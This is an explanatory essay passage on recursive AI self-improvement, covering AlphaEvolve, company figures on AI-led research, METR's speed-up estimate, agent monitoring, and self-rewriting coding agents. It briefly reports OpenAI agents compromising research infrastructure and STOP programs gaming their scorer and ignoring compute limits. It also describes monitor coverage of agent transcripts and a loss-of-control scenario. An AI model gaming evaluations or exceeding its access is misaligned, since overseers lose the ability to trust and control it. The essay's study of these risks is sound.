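Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It is an evolutionary search like Thompson's, but its designs are computer programs and a language model makes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the model as the source of mutations and a separate evaluator as the fitness function, another name for the score. A run goes like this:

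1. A person describes the problem in words, supplies a simple starting program and writes the evaluator.
2. The software picks some of the better programs found so far and asks the language model to modify them.
3. It compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best of the programs that work correctly join the store, and the software returns to step 2.

The language model makes this search much less random than Thompson's. A random edit to a page of code nearly always breaks it, as Lenat found with EURISKO's early rules. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so it tends to produce the sort of edit a programmer would try.

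The search can also keep tidy programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions MAP-Elites, a technique that sorts programs into classes by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best in each class. A short program can therefore survive even if a longer one scores higher, and later programs can descend from it.

AlphaEvolve has worked on computing infrastructure as well as mathematics. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists its work on data centre scheduling, a hardware circuit design, compiler-generated code and a matrix multiplication kernel, which is a low-level routine that carries out one operation on a chip. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a faster kernel can make the next model cheaper to train. That model could then power a later version of AlphaEvolve.

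This loop is weak because a faster kernel delivers the same model sooner without making it better at proposing changes. Yampolskiy made the same point about extra memory. A company could use the savings for a larger training run and get a better model, but people would have to decide to do so, and an evaluator that times a kernel would not measure the benefit. People also wrote the procedure that chooses which programs to build on.

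Engineers can read the scheduling rules and kernels that AlphaEvolve produces, because they are program text, and can check whether a rewritten circuit computes the same thing as the original. Getting a useful result still takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and working out which rewards guided it to valid solutions. Thompson and Layzell had the same trouble with their scores.

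### How much research the companies say their models do

AlphaEvolve needs a problem for which somebody has already defined a way to score solutions. Much of AI research has no such score. Two companies have published figures on how much AI research their models do, but both compiled the figures themselves from internal records that the public can't see.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the number of lines doesn't measure the quality of the code.

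Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had criticised an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. By October, staff with access to the best internal model put the figure at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That number can't be taken at face value, because people put little effort into answering informal polls on a chat platform, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

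Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these figures don't carry over to real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

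Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents work on an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and used roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

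Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken a detour. They showed Claude the work up to each of those points and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the person's 64% of the time. Choosing only detours favoured the model. In a second set of 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge rated the model's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time.

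In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did, using a scale from 0 to 5 that the research organisation Epoch AI had devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the top three levels:

- **Level 3:** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
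- **Level 4:** AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's word for this is "leads".
- **Level 5:** AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with nobody involved.

Claude led 1% of the work in March, then 3, 12, 14 and 22% in the following months, and 26% in August, according to Globaia, a site that charts data on AI progress. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

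"Leads" is too strong a word for work that a person requests and then approves. The ratings are also rough, because Claude made them. They matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude isn't an especially bad judge, but collaborating and leading are only one level apart. The steep rise is more believable than the exact figure of 26%.

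OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI processing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

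eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent might spend eight hours on something a person would finish in one, or the reverse. Success rates are more informative. They rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

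### Whether models are improving faster

A company could automate most of its research tasks and still not produce better models much sooner. If AI does half of the work ten times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 55% of the original time, which makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Engineers first applied this principle, called Amdahl's law, to computers, and Anthropic says it has already run into the same limit.

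*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate, used similar reasoning to put the speed-up in overall AI progress at only 1.15 or 1.2 times, compared with 1.6 times for engineering. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms (experiments also need computing power), and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

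Anthropic's own estimates were higher, and they rose through the autumn. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cites two later documents that Anthropic published with new models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

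METR's researchers then worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They published their assessment on 5 November. They examined models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and included models that Anthropic had not released. The scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

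Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the researchers. They were confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. From these two figures, forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

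This is the best evidence so far that models help to build better models at a faster rate, and it has some large holes:

- The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work.
- Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better than it was. Adding other companies' models to the data lowers the speed-up to 1.4 times.
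- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would hand others "a roadmap", and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

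People also disagree about the shape of the progress curve. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models' scores rule that out. Even if the rate has increased, Premise 3 also requires each gain to speed up the next. The pace may instead have doubled once and will stay there, and Globaia reports that METR's data aren't yet enough to distinguish the two possibilities.

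METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

### Unread code and opaque weights

This work produces two very different things, program code and trained weights, and people fail to understand them for different reasons.

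Most of the code is unread, or may soon be. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. An engineer can approve 800 fixes without learning what four years of making them would have taught.

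Claude's code isn't especially hard to read. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. By good they partly mean that another engineer can understand it and build on it. Large programs were also too big for any one person to know long before AI wrote them. But now there may be nobody who knows a given part from having written it. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore."

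The companies are responding by having AI do more of the reading. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they go in. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. People had missed these bugs, so the tool is useful, but it would still have missed the other two-thirds.

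People also review only a small share of what the agents do. Anthropic's main internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at a time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Software screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000, which people then reviewed. A second program reads the agents' transcripts and flags about 100,000 a week, which Globaia gives as one or two in every thousand. About 50 of these reach a person, so people look at roughly one transcript in every one or two million. These reviewers are looking for misconduct, so they wouldn't necessarily learn how the resulting code works.

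More staff, more time or a slower pace would fix these problems, but none of them would be enough for people to understand the weights. The gap Creel describes between knowing the code and knowing the algorithm would remain.

Interpretability researchers try to close this gap. They record a model's internal activity and look for patterns that accompany a recognisable idea, such as a particular city or a mistake in a program. Then they strengthen or suppress a pattern and see how the model's answer changes, much as Thompson clamped cells and Luo reset a memory. Their job is easier than Thompson's in one respect, because they can inspect every number that affects the result and rerun the network as often as they like. But a large model has billions of these numbers. Researchers can partly explain particular behaviours and trace some of the steps behind particular answers, but they have not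 broken a whole large model down into parts with known functions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not fully understand even much smaller optimizers.

This opacity comes from gradient-based training, which produces opaque weights whoever writes the program, and not from AI doing the research. In Anthropic's early days people wrote the code themselves, and the first Claude's weights were already opaque. If a company banned AI from its research, it would progress more slowly and its staff would know the code better, but its next model would still be opaque.

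AI assistance leaves less time for explaining each model. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in 2026, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Thompson's much smaller circuit went unexplained for years. Interpretability researchers can often reuse methods from one model on the next, and AI can help with their research too, but it is unclear whether it will help enough. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for research went to safety work, of which interpretability is only a part. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Both figures are underestimates, because Anthropic classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

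### A general model and the people around it

The argument about a narrow system doesn't fit these companies very well, because Claude and OpenAI's models are general. They learned from an enormous range of text, and they can write a kernel, plan an experiment or draft a letter. This breadth is probably why they are useful for research, since research involves so many kinds of task. It also makes premise 3 easier to believe, but it brings the case closer to Good's machine.

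People at leading AI companies decide which results to pursue, rather than leaving the choice to a single score. Epoch AI divided the work of researchers and engineers at these companies into 62 tasks and rated how much of each AI usually does. AI already leads in writing code, launching training runs and reviewing code. It only helps people think when they choose what to work on, allocate computing power and decide what to release. Epoch calls these ratings best guesses, but they are consistent with OpenAI's account that people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

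People can also stop the process, at least in part. On 20 July 2026, after OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. In August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because early evidence suggested the model had dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59% in the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so OpenAI's research as a whole continued at nearly the same scale.

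The self-improving system here is therefore a company, including its staff, tools and current model. Yampolskiy describes a limited kind of self-improvement in which scientists use ever better software. That description fitted AI companies well in 2023, but less so when the software does most of the coding and leads a quarter of the research.

Anthropic argues that the work still left to people may matter less than it seems. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while brilliant new ideas come years apart. If so, models with little judgement about what is worth doing could still drive a good deal of improvement, as long as a few people supply that judgement. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic is describing its own product, and choosing which of a thousand small experiments to believe also takes judgement. OpenAI expects researchers to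 spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

The company also describes a future in which models build their successors and today's rare misbehaviour becomes more frequent and less understood, until people lose control. Some of the conditions for that already exist. When the automated reviewer approves a change that Claude wrote, one opaque model has checked the work of another, and perhaps nobody has read the code, even if it is easy to read.

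## What keeps a self-improving process going, and why most have stopped

Premise 3 contains two claims, that a better version is also a better improver and that the loop therefore continues. The second doesn't follow from the first, as an ordinary piece of software shows.

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can compile itself. Suppose they add a new method for making programs run faster:

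1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result can apply the new method to other programs, but it runs slowly itself because the old compiler built it.
2. This compiler translates its own source code, applying the method to itself, and the result runs faster.
3. The faster compiler translates the source code again and produces exactly the same program as in step 2.

The maintainers of GCC, a widely used compiler, build it in these three steps and treat a difference between the last two results as a sign of a bug.

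Steps 2 and 3 need no human help, but the compiler only gets faster. A faster compiler contains no new methods for the next round, so a programmer has to supply them.

### How gains add up

A simple model describes the difference between a process that stalls and one that keeps going. Suppose each gain is *r* times the one before. If the first gain is 10 points, the total is

10 + 10*r* + 10*r*² + 10*r*³ + …

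When *r* is below 1, this total approaches 10 ÷ (1 − *r*) and never passes it. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Generations | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 30 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 100 | 159.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 87.8 | 200 | 572.7 |
| Limit | 20 | 100 | None | None |

For the compiler, *r* is 0. After three generations, a process with an *r* of 0.9 is only six points behind one with an *r* of 1.1, although the first will never get past 100. A short run is therefore weak evidence of how a long one would go. Some of the experiments in the earlier sections also lasted only a few days or a limited number of rounds, so their stopping doesn't prove that the gains had run out.

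The model leaves out a lot. In practice, *r* changes from one generation to the next, and some changes make a system worse. Generations can also get shorter or longer, which affects the speed of progress as much as the size of each gain does. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, the measured gains must eventually shrink, even if the system's ability keeps growing. People can also restart a stalled process by giving it a new idea or a better component, as the programmer does for the compiler.

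### A good score can be a poor guide to later progress

People who build self-improving systems usually score them on ordinary work and assume that getting better at that work also makes the systems better at improving themselves. Researchers have checked this assumption in coding agents, which combine a foundation model (a large neural network trained on broad data) with a scaffold (the ordinary code, prompts and tools around it). Several groups have built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes one such system, which keeps an archive of agents and scores each on programming problems. Editing the scaffold is itself programming, so the paper takes higher scores as evidence of "the capacity for further self-improvement".

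Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the scores used to guide the search for better agents predict later progress poorly. For each agent in the family trees that two earlier systems had produced, they compared the score that had guided the search with the best result any of its descendants achieved. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' success.

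Their own system instead rates an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 4 problems out of 10, and its two children solve 7 and 8. The agent's rating is then 19 out of 30. A second agent solves 6, but its children solve 5 and 4, so its rating is 15 out of 30. The earlier systems would tend to build on the second agent, whereas this one favours the first.

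The family rating correlated with later success at 0.63 and 0.78 on two sets of problems. It has a built-in advantage because it uses some descendants' results, although Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the comparison. The final agents differed less. On one set of 60 problems, the starting agent solved 24, the earlier systems' agents solved 30 and 32, and the new system's agent solved 34. A lead of two problems is too small to prove much, so the correlations are the more important result.

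The family rating makes better use of an outside test, but people still have to supply the test. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that EURISKO depended on its user to judge its results, and that today's agents still need reliable ways to evaluate and check their own changes.

Even a rising score on a sound test doesn't show that the improver has improved, because a fixed improver can also produce steadily better agents. The direct check is to run the system again with the improver frozen. *Hyperagents* (2026) includes such a control, which keeps the agent that edits the others in its initial form. If the full system did no better than this control, the changes to its improver would not have helped.

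### Testing each change costs time and money

A self-improving process has to test both whether a design works and whether a changed improver goes on to produce better designs. The second test takes more resources, as Lenat found with EURISKO's rules.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried to do without these tests. Their system, ELITE, works as follows:

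1. A language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven separate improvements.
2. It builds each one as a modified copy of the same agent.
3. Simple automatic checks discard copies that don't run or that break basic rules about what an agent may change.
4. The model reads the remaining copies, decides which changes are useful and compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them.
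5. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the current one. Otherwise the current agent stays.

ELITE decides what to keep without giving new agents any programming problems to solve. The researchers tested the agents on such problems only afterwards, to find out whether they had improved. ELITE raised the share of problems solved from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. The Darwin and Huxley systems did slightly better, at 86.7% and 88.3%, but each ran about 800 tests along the way. They took 43 and 16 hours, compared with 5 for ELITE, and cost about $45 and $30, compared with $8.

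ELITE's agents also did better on a different set of problems, solving 73.3% compared with the starting agent's 64.0%. Scores for the other two systems' agents barely changed on that set, which suggests that selection had partly adapted those agents to the particular problems in their tests.

So testing is less of a barrier than it looked, at least for changes that a language model can judge by reading. But the automatic checks were essential. Without them, the average result over three runs was 59.4%, slightly below the agents' starting score. Choosing by reading alone is risky, because one of the seven copies in the first successful round solved only 3.3% of the problems.

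Using fewer resources per generation doesn't stop the gains from shrinking, either. When Ren and colleagues reviewed one run of ten generations, they found that the first accepted change had added 21.7 percentage points. Four later ones added a total of 5.0, and two of those four made the agent worse. If *r* had been constant, those figures would put it at about 0.2. But in a second experiment, with a different scaffold and a stronger model, the first accepted change added less than two points and the next two added almost seven. The total gain was 11.7 points after six accepted changes, so an early stall isn't inevitable.

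### The parts that cannot change set a ceiling

A search can't find a design outside its search space, and a self-improving process can't improve a part it can't change. Each process below had at least one important part that it couldn't change.

| Process | What changed in the improver | What stayed fixed or depended on people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | Its speed | Its source code |
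| EURISKO | Its rules and slots | The main loop, because edits to it caused bugs |
| Self-trained optimizers | Their weights | Their network structure, the practice tasks and the selection procedure |
| Self-rewriting coding agents | Their scaffolds | The language model |
| AI companies | The model, the code and the tools | Most decisions about what to pursue |

The form of a design can also limit a search that could reach better designs in principle, as AM's lengthening definitions did.

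Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain how a fixed level of ability leads to shrinking gains. They compare an AI agent looking for improvements to a robot picking apples. The robot works fast but can reach only the lower branches, while a person works slowly and can reach the whole tree. If robots do all the picking, the share of apples left on the tree is

*h* × e^(−*kx*) + (1 − *h*)

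where *h* is the share within reach, *x* is how much effort the robots put in and *k* is how quickly they find apples. Take a tree of 100 apples with 60 in reach, and suppose each day's work removes half of the reachable apples that are left. The robots pick 30 on the first day, 15 on the second and an average of 7.5 on the third. This is the gain model with an *r* of 0.5, and however many robots join in, 40 apples will stay on the tree.

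Some evidence from AI research is consistent with this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes, and about 20 of them together cut the training time by 11%. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, the hand-designed optimizer Muon cut the time by 21%, while two contributions credited to AI systems cut it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. Cunningham and Shetty reported these results in April 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so agents today may get further.

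Their model predicts a burst of progress whenever a better model arrives, followed by another slowdown. The process would sustain itself only if each generation improved the next by more than the last one did, which means an *r* above 1. That depends partly on how the apples, which stand for useful ideas, are distributed on the tree. If many hang just above the robot's current reach, each small increase in height yields enough apples to build a taller robot, but if few do, the robot stops growing.

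### An improver has to be good enough to start

Feedback can also make a system worse, because if a change damages the improver, the damaged version makes the next change. In an experiment by Zelikman's group at Stanford, Microsoft and OpenAI, the system got better or worse depending on which language model the group used.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how much it improved programs for a difficult puzzle. In the puzzle, a program receives strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of 1s. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct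 labels for new strings.

With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement. The resulting improvers used known search methods, such as keeping several good candidates at once and taking fewer risks as the budget ran down. One of the better improvers also worked on five other problems without further changes. It raised the score on a standard logic problem from 21% to 75%, but on a problem of assigning facilities to locations it raised the score only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

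With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance fell on average, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. Some of its edits did little harm to a short program for the puzzle but broke the much longer improver. Some broken improvers returned the original program unchanged, and once the search selected one of those, no further progress was possible. With Mixtral, another model, performance fell more slowly because most of its edits were trivial.

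GPT-3.5 started with the higher score, 65% to GPT-4's 61%, so anyone who chose a model by its first result would have picked the one that later got worse. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in coding agents.

Models have improved so much since 2023 that this threshold is no longer a serious obstacle for small scaffolds. ELITE worked with two cheaper recent models as well as an expensive one. But a better improver is also better at finding flaws in how it is scored. In one of the early STOP experiments, an improved program returned its answers in an unexpected format and was scored as more than 1,000% accurate. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on the computing budget, programs that ignored the limits did better, and the search kept them.

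### Whether feedback can outrun these limits

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated self-improvement with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that human technology has progressed fairly steadily because the brains producing it have stayed much the same. If an AI could redesign itself, he expected its progress either to die out or to accelerate sharply, and to stay steady only under a narrow range of conditions. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one more on average, and grows if it triggers more than one.

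Hanson replied that this sort of feedback is neither new nor rare. People have long used tools to make better tools, and economies grow in much the same way, without one small team leaving everyone else behind. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, set up a laboratory to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The tools were influential, but the laboratory didn't get far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson thought progress usually comes from many small innovations by different people, and that a single project would find only a few of them.

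The small experiments fit Hanson's view better, because nearly every one needed people to supply the next important idea. But they are weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he was discussing a system that could redesign its entire improver, whereas each of these systems had crucial parts it couldn't change.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a third possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which improvement is spread across many AI systems. AI research consists of many tasks, such as proposing network designs, tuning settings, and building and testing systems. Separate AI services could take over these tasks one by one, and each service would help people build the others. The field as a whole would then improve itself, although no service would rewrite its own code.

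This arrangement gets around some of the limits, because one service can test another's output and replace parts that are fixed in the other. But Drexler assumes that AI will gradually automate every human task, which critics of fast self-improvement dispute. He also expected automated searches to depend on people to define their search spaces "for some time to come", and that was still largely true of the learned optimizers. Research at AI companies is now spread over many tasks, as in his picture, but a single general model does a large share of them.

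Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the question into something measurable. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the rate of further discovery in two ways. They change how hard the next idea is to find, and they make AI models more capable, which helps with the search. The economists add the two effects together:

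total feedback = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, algorithms 1% better make models 0.5% more capable, and models 1% more capable speed up discovery by 0.8%. These invented figures give a total of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. When algorithms improve by 1%, discovery speeds up by only 0.7%, so the percentage growth rate falls. If models 1% more capable sped up discovery by 1.6% instead, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate without any increase in staff or computing power.

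This threshold is harder to meet than the one in the gain model. A process with a total below 1 can keep improving indefinitely, though at a declining percentage rate. In both models, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow once machines can design better machines, contrary to Good's inference that it "unquestionably" would. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement by autonomy, as an AI system "fully autonomously" developing its successor, but autonomy doesn't determine whether progress speeds up. The compiler improves itself without human help but gains nothing after the first time, and a company run by people could in principle pass the threshold.

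Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, to estimate whether AI companies' progress would keep accelerating on its own. They calculate that it would if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, though this figure seems to be rising. The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are weak evidence, and it predates METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic. The true figure could be above or below 15%.

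A shortage of computing power for experiments, data, or people with good judgement could also weaken the feedback later. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether the system would still be narrow

The economists also consider that AI might get much better at AI research, or only at scoring well on tests of it, without improving at other work. The loop might then run fast but have little effect on the rest of the economy. An even narrower system might become excellent at one kind of optimization and then stall, because AI research needs other kinds of improvement too.

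The self-trained optimizers are the best evidence that a narrow system can improve itself to some extent, because improving themselves took nearly the same skill as their task. But a rule for adjusting weights can't produce a different network structure or detect that its practice tasks have become too easy. To get past such limits, a system would need to choose new tests, judge changes that require too many resources to try, and redefine its own search space. In the cases so far, people did that work, or a language model trained on a vast range of human writing did part of it.

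Engineers could instead add a second narrow system to search for network structures, a third to devise tests, and so on. Each would be narrow, as in Drexler's proposal, but together they would do most of what AI researchers do.

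## Whether understanding is lost over many generations

If a process runs for hundreds of generations, people have hundreds of chances to miss something. According to premise 4, whatever they miss in one version carries over into later ones. If so, small gaps in understanding would add up until nobody understood the process at all.

### Do small gaps add up?

Suppose engineers review every change to a self-improving program and have a 95% chance of fully understanding each one, independent of the others. Suppose also that they never later come to understand a change they didn't understand at first. Even with this careful review, the chance that they have fully understood every change falls to about 8% after 50 changes (0.95^50).

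The arithmetic is right, but it is about the program's history. People mostly need to understand the current program, which may contain little of what earlier versions contained. If a program has ten parts and each change replaces the oldest part with a new one, nothing of the original is left after ten changes.

| Changes so far | Chance that people understood every change | Chance that people understand every part of the current program |
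|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 50 | 8% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 60% |

A bigger program would have more gaps because it has more parts, but in this example the number of generations that produced it makes no difference.

Unlike in this example, engineers working on real programs tend to leave code alone if they don't understand it, because they can't tell what a change would break. If they replaced obscure parts only half as often as clear ones, the obscure share of the program would settle at about 9.5% instead of 5%. If they replaced obscure parts a tenth as often, it would settle at about a third. If they never replaced them, the whole program would eventually become obscure. The embryo-layout genes that Yudkowsky describes show how long a part can last once enough others depend on it.

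The gaps are also connected. A reviewer who misreads one change will probably misread the next one that relies on it, and someone who understands ten parts separately may still not know how they interact. But gaps can close. Thompson and Layzell learned a good deal about the tone circuit by studying its ancestors, which they could do only because they had the evolutionary record.

Premise 4 therefore depends on what a process keeps and what it throws away, and the cases differ a lot.

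| Process | How well people could explain its products | What happened to the obscure parts |
|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | Mostly, after years | An unexplained response to pulse length lasted from an early ancestor to the final circuit |
| Detector search | Three designs in detail | A simplification routine removed components that did nothing |
| EURISKO | Fairly well, because its rules were readable | Lenat deleted rules he thought were wrong |
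| Self-trained optimizers | Nobody seems to have tried | Training kept adjusting the weights |
| Self-rewriting coding agents | Readable scaffold, opaque language model | The language model stayed the same |
| AI companies | Readable but often unread code, opaque weights | Code stays until someone replaces it, while each new model gets new weights |

The tone circuit supports premise 4 best. The search changed the circuit for thousands of generations but kept the one mechanism that nobody could identify. Code at AI companies may follow the same pattern, since old code usually stays in use as long as it works.

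Training would make a new AI model's weights opaque even if people had perfectly understood the previous model. Because each model's own training is enough to make it opaque, an advance in interpretability could help people understand the newest model even if nobody had ever explained the older ones.

### Hardware, weights and code

Premise 2, that selecting designs only for performance does not favour ones people can understand, also held more strongly in some cases than in others. Much of the difference comes from what the designs were made of.

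Physical hardware is the hardest to explain, because a circuit can depend on properties that aren't in its diagram, and measuring it can stop it from working. Weights are easier to inspect, but they are numbers with no labels to explain what they do. Program code usually has names, comments and separate functions, even when a language model writes it.

The medium doesn't determine whether people can understand a design, though. Lange and colleagues condensed most of a small neural network's skill into one line of mathematics, and code can be hard to follow. The messiest code often comes from genetic programming, which evolves programs by randomly changing them and swapping pieces between them. These programs tend to bloat, which means they keep growing long after their scores stop improving, mostly by gaining code that has no effect.

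One common explanation is that useless code protects a program's offspring from harmful edits. If a program has only ten lines, all of which matter, a random edit to one line always hits something important. With 90 useless lines added, only one edit in ten does, so the offspring are much more likely to work as well as their parent. The useless lines don't improve the program's own score, but selection keeps them because programs that have them leave more surviving descendants. Over many generations, selection on performance can therefore favour clutter, which is worse for legibility than the indifference described in premise 2.

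Bloat is more of a nuisance than a barrier to understanding. Software can delete a program's lines one at a time and check whether anything changes, much as Thompson clamped unused cells, and the score can penalize length. Neither remedy helps much when every part does something and all the parts depend on one another.

### Selection that produces separate parts

Living things have many parts that people can study one at a time, such as hearts and eyes, even though natural selection does not favor designs for being easy to understand. Biologists call a design modular if it consists of groups of closely connected parts with few connections between the groups. Modular designs suit functional decomposition, so the conditions that produce them are directly relevant to premise 2.

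Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that changing goals are one such condition. For example, a circuit with four inputs might first have to detect whether the first two differ *and* the last two differ, and later whether the first two differ *or* the last two differ. A modular circuit, with a separate part for each pair, needs to change only its final step, whereas a tangled one might need rebuilding. The modular circuit therefore has the advantage if the goal keeps switching.

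Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that the successive goals must share the same subproblems, as these two do. Goals that change in this way can also make evolution much faster than a constant goal. The earlier evidence came from simulations of systems such as logic circuits, so Kashtan and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve mathematically to show why this happens.

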